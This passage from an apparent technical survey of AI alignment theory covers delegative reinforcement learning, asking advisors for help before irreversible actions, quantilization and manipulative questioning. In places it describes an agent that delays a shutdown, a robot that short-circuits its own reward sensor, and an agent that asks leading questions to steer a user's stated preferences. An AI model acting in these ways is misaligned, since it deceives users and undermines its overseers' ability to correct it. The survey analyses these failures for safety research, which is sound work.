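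The user says "gravel" on Friday in both cases, so the agent can't tell from that answer which kind of change took place. It could ask on Monday which experiences the user would regard as finding out what they like. This helps only if the user has a view, and the problem is harder when the agent's own questions may have caused the change.

The agent may also predict the user's later opinion instead of waiting for it. Some other alignment proposals rely on predicting what a person would write after long thought. Kosoy warned that the predicted answer might come from a future in which a hostile AI has taken over and is writing it. In her model, the agent trusts a predicted answer only as far as today's user would, so it is protected if the user knows of the danger.

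### Users who are still learning what they like

People may behave inconsistently even when their values are fixed, because they are still finding out what those values are. Someone might watch many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. The person chooses repeatedly and experiences the reward each time, while the observer sees only the choices.

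They considered two assumptions about how the person learns. The first is that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning their average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well by recommending whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these recommendations exceeds the person's own by at most 1.

But under this assumption, the observer can't learn how much the person values anything else. A person who watches only thrillers may value thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0, or may like all films equally. They have no regret in either case, so no amount of watching them will show which is true.

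The second assumption is that the person follows the softmax rule, using reward estimates that gradually become accurate. The observer can then infer each option's value from how often the person chooses it. If β = 1 and the person eventually chooses thrillers over comedies 73 per cent of the time, thrillers are worth about 1 unit more than comedies, because ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks to zero as the person's own error does, provided the person does not almost entirely abandon any option. The observer must also know β, which fixes the scale of the values.

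This result also limits the loss from bad recommendations, because small errors in the estimates cause only small losses. The bound is weak if the person rarely picks some options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the observer can learn to reproduce the person's eventual pattern of choices with an error bound without this weakness.

A dialogic agent could ask the thriller fan about comedies, but a fan who has never watched one can only guess whether they would like it. Subjective regret treats this guess and its uncertainty as part of the user's beliefs. The agent should therefore suggest a comedy if the user thinks trying one is worth an evening.

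### When the agent's model of the user is wrong

All these methods assume something about the user, for example that refusals are random, lies are rare, or choices follow the softmax rule. If the assumption is false, more data may make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion.

In the 2024 paper discussed earlier, Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes of this kind matter in inverse reinforcement learning. If the user follows the softmax rule, assuming the wrong noise level is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. But assuming the wrong discount factor can be serious. Suppose the user values lettuce at 1 and asparagus at 1.2, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per year. Lettuce is ready now and asparagus takes two years, so the asparagus is worth 1.2 × 0.8² = 0.77 to the user today. An observer infers both present values correctly from the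 user's choices but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so it concludes that the user values asparagus at only 0.77/0.99² = 0.78. When both vegetables are ready to pick, it brings the lettuce, although the user prefers asparagus.

They proved that a tiny error about the discount factor or how the environment works can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. The discount factor matters because potential shaping is guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged only if it uses the user's own γ. Under a slightly different factor, the shaping terms include a real reward for reaching certain states, and scaling up Φ can make that reward arbitrarily large. These are worst cases, and a learner with good reason to expect modest, simple rewards may do better.

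Kosoy's regret bound is similarly vulnerable because it assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. *Agnostic* learning drops this assumption and aims for the best available approximation. Kosoy wrote that theorists understand agnostic learning well when the learner works from a fixed set of examples, but that she knew of no agnostic result for reinforcement learning. She proposed using incomplete models, which describe some regularities in the user's beliefs and leave the rest open, but warned that they may not be enough to prevent disasters.

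A numerical answer can show the agent that all of its hypotheses are wrong. For example, if every hypothesis puts the user's probability of rain at either 0.9 or 0.2 and the user says 0.5, none of them fits. But an agent that allows for careless answers may treat the 0.5 as a slip and keep the same hypotheses.

### Checking predictions on random questions

Kosoy thinks an agent can remain safe even when it cannot fully model the user. She treats the user's beliefs as a function from questions to answers. The agent draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the user's answers, and then asks. If the predictions are right, it has evidence about the user's beliefs that doesn't depend on any prior. It can then take only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline policy.

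The statistical part of the argument is sound. If a model predicts at least 5 per cent of the answers wrongly, the chance that it gets all 90 random questions right is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1 per cent. This holds however complicated the user is, as long as their answers are stable and the agent chose the model before seeing the test. If the agent tries 1,000 such models on the same 90 questions, about ten could pass by luck. It would need 225 questions to keep the chance of any of them passing below 1 per cent.

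Accurate predictions do not ensure safe actions, because the guarantee covers only average accuracy across questions. If one question in a million concerns a catastrophe, a random sample of 90 will almost certainly not include one. The agent would need about 4.6 million correct predictions to show, with the same confidence, that a model is wrong on fewer than one question in a million.

The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so even rare errors in its model can determine its choice. Suppose it has 1,000 plans and the model correctly predicts what the user would say about 990 of them, none of which is worth more than 0.8. For the other ten, the model predicts a reward of 1, but the user would say 0. The model is 99 per cent accurate, yet the agent will always pick one of the ten bad plans.

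In this case the agent can protect itself by asking the user about the chosen plan before carrying it out. It needs at most ten such questions to find all the bad plans. Quantilization also helps, since a plan drawn at random from the 100 with the highest predictions has only a one in ten chance of being bad. Neither remedy requires the agent to have the right model of the user. But asking directly requires the user to be able to judge the plan, and the user may be unable to judge the complex plans for which the agent most needs predictions.

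The test also compares predictions with what the user says, so if the user makes the same mistake every time, a model that predicts the mistake will pass. Kosoy concedes that there is another limit if the dialogic design must include debate, in which the agent also argues against its own explanations. The agent may be certain how the user would answer a question, but it can't test every possible rebuttal, so it can't be certain that none would change the user's mind.

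## Handing over decisions when mistakes cannot be undone

A robot looks after a garden with two unlabelled taps. One waters the beds, and the other releases a weedkiller that permanently ruins the soil. The robot has to turn one on, but nothing it can see shows which is which.

The garden example is adapted from the one that opens Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the first environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 in every round, and action *b* leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second environment, *a* and *b* are swapped. If the agent's first action is *a* with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)γ in the first environment and pγ in the second. At least one of these is γ/2 or more, so as γ approaches 1, every agent loses about half of the total reward or more in at least one environment.

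Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that avoid the problem. Some hold only if there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and reset the environment after each one. Still others compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its earlier mistakes, so the lasting damage from those mistakes doesn't count as regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

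Active learning has a similar gap. Its theorems count the learner's questions but assume that no step does permanent damage. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write that they know of no active learning results that account for irreversible harm. The query bounds described earlier therefore don't show how an agent should behave when it acts while still learning.

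The agent has to get the missing knowledge without trial and error. A dialogic agent would ask its user about the taps. In an older line of work, also largely Kosoy's, the agent can hand over the decision instead.

### An advisor who knows the goal

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent can let an advisor choose the action in any round, and it sees what the advisor does. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward function, which makes the setting a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent learns both what is valuable and what is safe from the advisor's choices.

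The advisor may make mistakes, but only of a certain kind. Let t be the planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter, so that 1 − γ is about 1/t. Let the loss L of an action be the share of the total value that it gives up, even with perfect play afterwards. The advisor must choose the best action most often, and an action with loss L may be at most

e^(−βL)

times as likely as the best one. The number β measures the advisor's rationality, and the theorem requires it to grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon gets longer.

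Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. The first leads to a trap, the second wastes a round, and the third earns a reward of 1. Suppose the horizon t is a million rounds and β is t^(2/3), or 10,000. Wasting a round has a loss of one in a million, so the advisor may do it up to 99 per cent as often as the best action. The trap has a loss of about 1, so the advisor may enter it at most e^(−10,000) times as often. The advisor can therefore make small mistakes often, but must almost never make an irreversible one. On its own, such an advisor might earn little more than half of the possible reward. The agent delegates until it has seen which action the advisor prefers, then takes that action every time and earns nearly all of the possible reward.

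The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent delegates whenever every available action has an expected loss above t^(−1/x)/β, where x is still to be chosen.

- When the agent acts alone, it loses at most t^(−1/x)/β in each of about t rounds, or t^(1−1/x)/β in total.
- When it delegates, the advisor's choice loses on the order of 1/β on average, because L·e^(−βL) is never more than 1/(eβ). Each delegation provides information on the order of t^(−2/x), and the agent's initial uncertainty is fixed, so it delegates on the order of t^(2/x) times. The total loss is t^(2/x)/β.

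The two totals grow equally fast when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both are then t^(2/3)/β, and this shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

One reader objected that an advisor who takes every action with some positive probability must eventually fall into the trap. Kosoy replied that the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon grows, so the chance of falling in within that time shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore applies to a family of agents and advisors, one pair for each horizon, and gives no guarantee for a single pair that runs for ever.

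### The closest proof of the dialogic goal

A corollary in the same paper drops the unrealistic assumption that the advisor knows the true environment. Each hypothesis now includes the advisor's beliefs about the environment, and the advisor acts almost rationally given those beliefs. The agent's prior must treat the beliefs as well calibrated. For example, among the hypotheses in which the advisor gives rain an 80 per cent chance, the agent must also give rain an 80 per cent chance. Kosoy proved that, as the horizon grows, the agent's expected reward *according to the advisor's beliefs* approaches the highest any policy could achieve.

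This is low subjective regret, proved two years before Kosoy proposed the dialogic scheme. She wanted it for much the same reason, which is that designers know much about the world that they can't write down as a prior, and an AI should do at least as well as that knowledge allows. A second corollary covers advisors whose beliefs include only environments that an agent could learn. The agent then approaches the best policy for each of those environments, not just the best policy on average.

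The corollary comes closest to proving that the dialogic goal is achievable, but it differs from that goal in three ways. First, its evidence consists of actions, so the advisor has to act almost flawlessly, judged by their own beliefs, whenever the stakes are high, whereas a dialogic user only has to answer questions. Second, it needs the calibration assumption, which the definition of subjective regret does not require. Third, it describes only the limit, so although it allows infinitely many hypotheses, it gives no bound on how long the horizon must be before the agent does well.

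### An advisor who only avoids disaster

Few people are as rational as the 2017 theorem demands. Kosoy weakened the demand later that year, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, by letting the agent observe the reward for itself. The 2019 paper gives the result in its most explicit form. It calls an advisor *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run.
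- The advisor takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

A sane advisor may still be a poor one. In a garden without traps, someone who acts entirely at random is sane as long as ε is small enough. An agent that always delegates can therefore do very badly, so it has to become better than its advisor.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how often the advisor would take each action in each state. The algorithm divides time into intervals of T rounds:

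1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take this action in this state under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. After each round, it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If it delegated, it uses the advisor's action as evidence as well as the resulting state.
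4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis from step 1, the agent takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, even if it has never seen the advisor take them, and a sane advisor never enters a trap. In the case of the two taps, the hypotheses differ on which one the advisor would use, so the agent delegates. When the advisor turns on the water, the probability of the wrong hypothesis drops to zero, so one delegation answers a question that the agent could not safely answer by experiment.

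Step 4 could discard the true hypothesis, but the chance that this ever happens is at most η(N − 1). Without this step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could block a useful action indefinitely.

The agent delegates only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η rule out the planned action, or when no action passes the check. Kosoy shows that each delegation then provides information on the order of ηε or more. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant times

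ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N/η²)(1/ε + A).

A is the number of actions, and τ is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the second covers mistakes that carry over from one interval to the next, the third covers time spent following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth covers delegations. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4).

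That figure is a share of the total reward. Over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, the total regret is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−3/4). With high probability, the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of 100 million rounds, the first power is a million and the second is a hundred.

The other factors in the bound are large, however. For any one hypothesis, the share of reward lost is at most

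C(N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(τ + 1))^(1/4) (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is an unspecified constant. Take ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, and suppose that C is 1. Over 100 million rounds, the theorem then guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 91 per cent of the reward. The bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), whereas the decision-tree guarantees compared a method's cost with the best possible by a factor that grew only as ln |H|. Any realistic set of hypotheses about a person's beliefs has far more than ten members. The theorem establishes that an agent can learn safely with little help, but it's no use as a practical guarantee. Kosoy expected that other bounds were possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions.

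### Similar situations in place of a prior

A list of hypotheses that includes the truth is hard to find, and Bayes' rule is hard to compute for a long list. Plaut and colleagues rely on similarity instead. In each round, their agent sees a situation described by n numbers, and either acts or asks an advisor, whom they call a mentor, what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities over all T rounds is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and its regret is the advisor's chance minus its own.

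The main assumption is *local generalization*. If the agent follows the advice for situation x′ when it is in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if a user has shown the robot how to prune a rose with twelve buds, the same cut should be almost as safe on one with thirteen.

This assumption alone is not enough. They proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the advisor would be certain to avoid.

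To see why, suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action is nearly harmless, but the chance that none causes a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

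The agent can do much better when the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Another is a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, provided the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

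The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. The agent takes that action only if it has already seen the advisor take it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the advisor. The learning method keeps wrong proposals rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both go to zero. This regret guarantee is much stronger than one in which only the average regret goes to zero, which would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became less frequent.

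In that model the agent only tries to avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions change the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can. In its analysis, the agent and the advisor start from the same state and each faces the results of its own actions, so an agent that ruins the garden on the first day gets no credit for how well it tends what is left.

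The proof reuses the earlier result. Since the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, the guarantee holds whatever they are, so they can represent the chance of ending up in worse states than the advisor would. The total chance goes to zero as T grows. Ending up in worse states can lose the agent at most T, the entire reward, so the expected loss grows more slowly than T.

Ignoring other factors, the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. For a million rounds, this comes to about 32,000 if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. In the second case the agent asks in more than half of the rounds, and ten numbers would probably be too few to describe even a flower bed. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask less if it started with a set of recorded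 examples.

They also compare their result with Kosoy's, which requires a finite number of states. Theirs allows infinitely many, which matters because real situations never repeat exactly. They say that her bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound in her theorem depends on the number of hypotheses instead. Her agent does have one advantage, which is that it approaches optimal behaviour even if the advisor seldom acts optimally, while theirs aims only to match the advisor.

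An agent that relies on similarity still needs prior knowledge of which differences matter. Hemlock looks like parsley, and a robot that compares plants by leaf shape could apply advice about one to the other. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place the two far apart. The agent doesn't need the full description, only a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, but they acknowledge that this is a major unsolved problem.

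### Learning with nobody to ask

As AI systems multiply, giving each one a human supervisor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore replaces the advisor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or follows a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The reward for acting changes only gradually from one situation to the next and is positive in the most familiar situation.

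They proved that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also proved that if every situation is at a distance T from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Acting even once risks a loss proportional to T, while never acting may give up a reward of 1 in every round.

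Between these extremes, they give a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. It experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and enlarges that region when it has more rounds to learn in. A safe default can therefore partly replace an advisor, as long as the agent starts in a familiar situation and dangers don't appear suddenly.

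### Doing no worse than the baseline

The dialogic proposal also has a safe default, the baseline policy. For agents that can't model their users, Kosoy proposed an extra requirement that limits a quantity she called *dangerousness*, with the baseline policy as the benchmark.

Choose any event S that the agent could observe, such as the end of the first season, and compare two policies. The first follows the baseline until S happens, and then switches to the best policy by the user's beliefs. The second follows the learning algorithm until S happens, and then makes the same switch. The dangerousness of the algorithm with respect to S is

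V(baseline until S; h∗) − V(learning algorithm until S; h∗),

where V is again the total reward that the user expects. Kosoy asks for this to be small, whatever event we choose.

The switch is meant to protect future opportunities. Suppose a meadow will earn 0.2 in total if the robot leaves it alone, and 0.4 if the robot farms it so hard that the soil is exhausted after a season. Farming earns 0.2 more. But the user thinks that an ideal policy, starting after that season, could bring the total to 0.8 with healthy soil and only 0.45 with exhausted soil. If S is the end of the season, farming has a dangerousness of 0.35, because it lowers the total a better robot could reach by that amount.

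Kosoy infers from this that if the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs favour a shutdown, the agent could at most delay it briefly, without doing lasting harm. A long delay would lose too much reward, and harming the user to prevent the shutdown would cause a permanent loss. Low dangerousness would also let designers use methods that nobody fully understands. The agent would produce a formal certificate of safety for each action, and people would need to trust only the procedure that checks the certificates.

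An agent that never departs from the baseline has a dangerousness of zero, so the hard part is meeting the requirement while being useful. Kosoy thought this might be possible with the random test questions described in the last section. But she wrote that the requirement appears infeasible if the dialogic design has to include debate, because the agent can't test every rebuttal. She presumably meant that it is infeasible for any agent that does more than follow the baseline.

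### What questions and delegated actions can each do

The reduced game has no option to delegate, but we can add one to compare delegating with querying. In the earlier choice between watering and waiting, one good query raised the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.75. If the agent instead lets the user act, and the user picks the wrong action one time in ten, the expected reward is 0.715. Delegating is therefore slightly worse than a good query, but better than a query with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being ugly.

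Delegation doesn't require the user to put anything into words, and there is no annotation for them to misunderstand. A gardener may know when to stop pruning without being able to explain the rule or give a probability. Delegation also deals with the immediate danger even if the agent learns nothing from it, because a safer decision-maker has already taken over. If the advisor is sane, watching them take an action once proves that it is safe in that state, whereas an answer proves this only if the user is right about the action and has understood the question.

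Questions can cover many more actions and situations than delegation. An advisor's action shows one thing that they would do in the present state, and little about what they would avoid. If an advisor takes a particular safe action 5 per cent of the time, the agent has to delegate 59 times in the same state before the chance of never seeing it falls below 5 per cent. The agent could instead ask once whether the action is safe, long before the decision arises. It can also ask about plans that the user could judge but not carry out. Delegation works only if the user can take the same actions as the agent, which rules out lifting a fallen oak or adjusting a thousand valves a second. The agent can also check a doubtful answer against other answers before it acts, whereas under delegation it sees a mistake only after the advisor has made it.

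Kosoy combined the two in a 2021 scheme. A user works on a long task and regularly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail without help, and how soon. These reports answer belief queries. At each step the agent either acts or hands over to the user. It learns what the user tends to do from the steps it hands over, and uses the reports to learn which actions the user is later glad of.

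The agent then quantilizes. For example, it might consider five plans the user could well have followed and choose the most promising. If the user's chance of ruining the task in the next hour is at most 1 per cent, the chance that any of the five plans would ruin it is at most 5 per cent. The agent takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs this extra risk. The aim, which Kosoy called the Hippocratic principle, is to leave the user no worse off, by their own beliefs, than if they had worked alone. This resembles low dangerousness with the user's behaviour as the baseline. The user no longer has to avoid every trap, but their estimates of short-term risk have to be well calibrated.

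### Whether anyone could be such an advisor

Kosoy conceded in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that even the weaker condition was unrealistic for humans. She wanted to study AI systems that help prevent catastrophes, but the theorem assumes an advisor who can already avoid all of them.

A reader argued further that an advisor would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning about the world to know which actions are catastrophic. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. People may act sensibly on their own, but not when they have to take over halfway through someone else's plan. Even if the agent had so far behaved exactly like the advisor, the advisor would not know the reasoning behind its actions.

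Kosoy's solution was to have the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning as they work, and to treat the diary as part of the environment. Since the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, it has to keep the diary too, and the advisor can read it before taking over. The reader replied that an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors still couldn't take over from an AI that was building one, and that requiring the AI to write out its plan first was just a demand for transparency. Kosoy accepted that description, but argued that designers wouldn't have to add transparency separately. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either.

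The diary answers the complaint about hidden reasoning, but Kosoy had no formal analysis of it. The diary also leaves a problem that arises when the agent outperforms the advisor. The theorem requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including those that only the agent would reach. Suppose a project takes forty steps, and the advisor has a 1% chance of choosing the best action at each step. The advisor's chance of completing the project perfectly is 10^(−80), but an agent that has learned the best actions can do so every time. The advisor might have taken any one of these steps, but together they lead to a state the advisor would almost certainly never have reached, where the advisor has only the agent's explanation to rely on.

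## Questions that mislead or influence the user

A question in a conversation can change the person who answers it, whereas active learning theory treats a question as a measurement that changes only what the learner knows.

A question can give the user new information. If the robot asks how likely the roses are to survive now that greenfly have reached the garden next door, a user who hadn't heard about the greenfly learns of them from the question. If the robot asks whether the chance is above or below 90 per cent, the number may raise the user's estimate. In a well-known experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimates were 25 per cent for people who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65. A question can also persuade the user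 by including an argument, or manipulate them by bypassing their judgement.

Even plain information can cause errors. Suppose the user thought the roses had an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and greenfly are four times as likely to appear if the roses are going to die. Learning that greenfly have appeared lowers the user's estimate to 50 per cent, which the user reports to the robot. If the robot assumes this estimate doesn't yet account for the greenfly, it will count them again and arrive at 20 per cent.

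The reduced game leaves out all these shifts and keeps only the extreme case, the ugly query, which ends the game with zero reward.

### When every question carries a risk

If each question independently has a 1 per cent chance of being ugly, and one ugly question is enough to ruin the game, the probability of getting through k questions safely is 0.99ᵏ, or about one half for k = 69. Asking more questions therefore increases the risk as well as trying the user's patience.

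The earlier example has 1,024 hypotheses, each with its own rewarded action. An agent that halves the set with each question needs ten questions to find the right hypothesis, so its expected reward is about 0.90. Asking about one action at a time takes about 512 questions on average, and the expected reward drops below 0.10.

The agent has more to lose by asking when it already has a good option, because it loses everything if the query is ugly. Bıyık and colleagues instead used a fixed penalty per question.

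The figure of 69 depends on the risk from each question being independent of the others. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the user is so suggestible that every question is ugly, and otherwise none is, the game survives any number of questions with probability 0.99. Dependence could also make the outcome worse, because a hundred questions that are harmless individually might together wear down a user's judgement.

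### Asking whether a question is dangerous

Because the labels are part of the world, the agent can ask about a query's danger before making it. In the choice between watering and waiting, one good query raised the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.75. Suppose the user is equally likely to think that query perfectly safe or to give it a 30 per cent chance of being ugly. If the agent makes the query without checking, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. If it first asks about the danger, it can make the query when the user thinks it safe and water otherwise, for an average of 0.675. The preliminary question is worth asking as long as its own risk is below about 5.6 per cent.

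Asking the user whether a question might mislead or influence them helps only if they have an opinion about that risk and their opinion could change what the agent does. Describing the question must also be safer than asking it. For example, "Would it cloud your judgement if I told you the neighbours hate your roses?" already gives the user the information that might cloud their judgement. Finally, the agent needs at least one question it can trust without checking, because otherwise every check would need its own check and the agent could never start.

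*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows when this sort of checking succeeds. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. An ordinary learner finds out about the shower only by standing in it, so nothing contradicts the reading. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower can check the reading against their answer. The paper proves that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2c different states, where c is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most three states are corrupt, observations from seven are enough, because the majority must be right.

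A dialogic agent could imitate either method, by asking about doubtful questions before it has told the user anything or by asking in several ways and comparing the answers. But the theorem assumes that the corruption ends when the agent leaves the situation that caused it, as it does when the robot steps out of the shower. If a manipulative question has influenced a user, it also affects every later answer.

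Users may also misjudge their weak points. In the game, their estimate of the danger is correct by definition, since the game calculates expected rewards from h∗. But a real user may be wrongly certain that nobody could change their mind. Low subjective regret then doesn't protect them, just as it didn't protect the user who was sure the plant was harmless.

### Choosing questions partly at random

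Kosoy's main defence is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper MIRI announced in 2015. The agent starts with a *base distribution* over questions, such as those a careful human assistant might ask. It ranks the questions by expected usefulness and draws one at random from the best fraction q, with probabilities proportional to those in the base distribution.

Drawing from the best fraction q of questions makes each question at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same limit applies to the total chance of asking a harmful question, even if all the harmful questions rank at the top. Drawing from the best tenth multiplies that chance by at most 10, and from the best hundredth by at most 100. An agent that always asked the top-ranked question would have no such limit.

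Suppose one question in a million is malicious under the base distribution, and q is 0.001. The risk of asking a malicious question is then at most 0.001 each time, and at most about 0.095 over 100 independent questions. To keep the total risk below 0.01, the agent would have to either raise q to about 0.01, which makes it less selective, or keep q at 0.001 and ask only ten questions.

Everitt and colleagues found that the same idea protects their agent, which picks a state at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6 per cent of the achievable reward in the long run. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of the achievable reward. An agent that knows about the corruption and uses Bayes' rule to correct for it can lose just as much, because it may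 have no evidence about which states are corrupt. The 6 per cent figure requires many good states, which in a dialogue would correspond to many useful questions.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines rankings that leave something out. The guarantee is strongest when the ranking can omit harms but not benefits. Suppose half the questions in the base distribution are probing, and each lowers the user's trust by 1 unit, while the other half are friendly, and each restores 1 unit. If the ranking omits trust and places the probing questions higher, an agent that draws from the top half loses 1 unit of trust with every question, even though the base distribution causes no loss on average. The possible loss has no upper limit if the unmeasured benefits have none.

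Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated control tasks and games where the score given to the agent differed from the real goal. Quantilizing agents did better at the real goal than score-maximising agents in all three. Compared with agents that imitated human players, they did clearly better in one task, but only at the most selective setting, and somewhat worse in the other two. It may therefore be hard to improve on copying a careful human questioner.

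In a long dialogue, harm can also come from a combination of questions. Suppose one question in ten leans slightly towards gravel, and ten such questions in a row would change the user's mind. Under the base distribution, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If the leaning questions rank highest, an agent with q = 0.1 asks nothing else. Each leaning question is then only ten times as likely as under the base distribution, which the bound allows, but the full sequence is certain. MIRI's announcement notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Kosoy has extended quantilization to policies that act over many steps, for cases where the unknown harm is a sum of separate penalties, an assumption that excludes harm arising only from the combination.

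### Are useful questions easier to find than malicious ones?

How useful the bound is depends on the base distribution. Kosoy's key assumption is that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one. If u is the share of useful questions in the base distribution and m is the share of malicious ones, the agent has to set q at about u to reach the useful questions, so the risk per question can be as high as m/u. In the table, m is always one in a million.

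| Share of useful questions | Greatest risk per question | Greatest risk over 100 independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Almost 1 |

What matters is the ratio between the shares, so it isn't enough for malicious questions to be rare.

The assumption is plausible at the start of a dialogue. "Does the dog eat plants?" is useful and easy to think of, while a question that takes over someone's judgement probably has to be tailored to that person. But the easy questions run out, and later ones may have to be long and technical, as many belief queries would be. That would lower u and raise the permitted risk. Kosoy expects an opposing effect, in which the agent gradually learns what corrupts its user and steers further away from it. She gives no estimate of either share.

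The assumption looks wrong for milder influence, because leading questions take no skill and people ask them by accident. In another experiment from 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, or when they "smashed into" each other. The answers averaged 34 miles an hour for "hit" and 41 for "smashed into". If one question in twenty is slanted like this, an agent with q = 0.05 could ask slanted questions every time without breaking the bound. To deal with this, the agent needs a model of how wording affects answers, or several wordings that bias answers in different directions.

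### Learning that the agent can steer

The harmful questions described so far arose by accident or by luck. An agent may also have a reason to influence the answers, depending on how it uses them.

Suppose a user is equally likely to want gravel or a lawn. Gravel is worth 1 to a user who wants it, a lawn is worth 0.5 to a user who wants one, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. A neutral question always gets a true answer, but a leading question gets the answer "gravel" nine times in ten, whatever the user wants.

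If the robot's goal is whatever the user ends up saying, the leading question has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the neutral one has 0.75, so the robot asks the leading question. If the robot instead treats the answer as evidence about what the user wanted all along, the leading question would give it no information. After asking it, the robot would have to guess gravel, with an expected value of 0.5, so it asks the neutral question.

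Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this difference in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change, on average, which reward function it learns. A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the environment determines the right reward function and the agent only discovers it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

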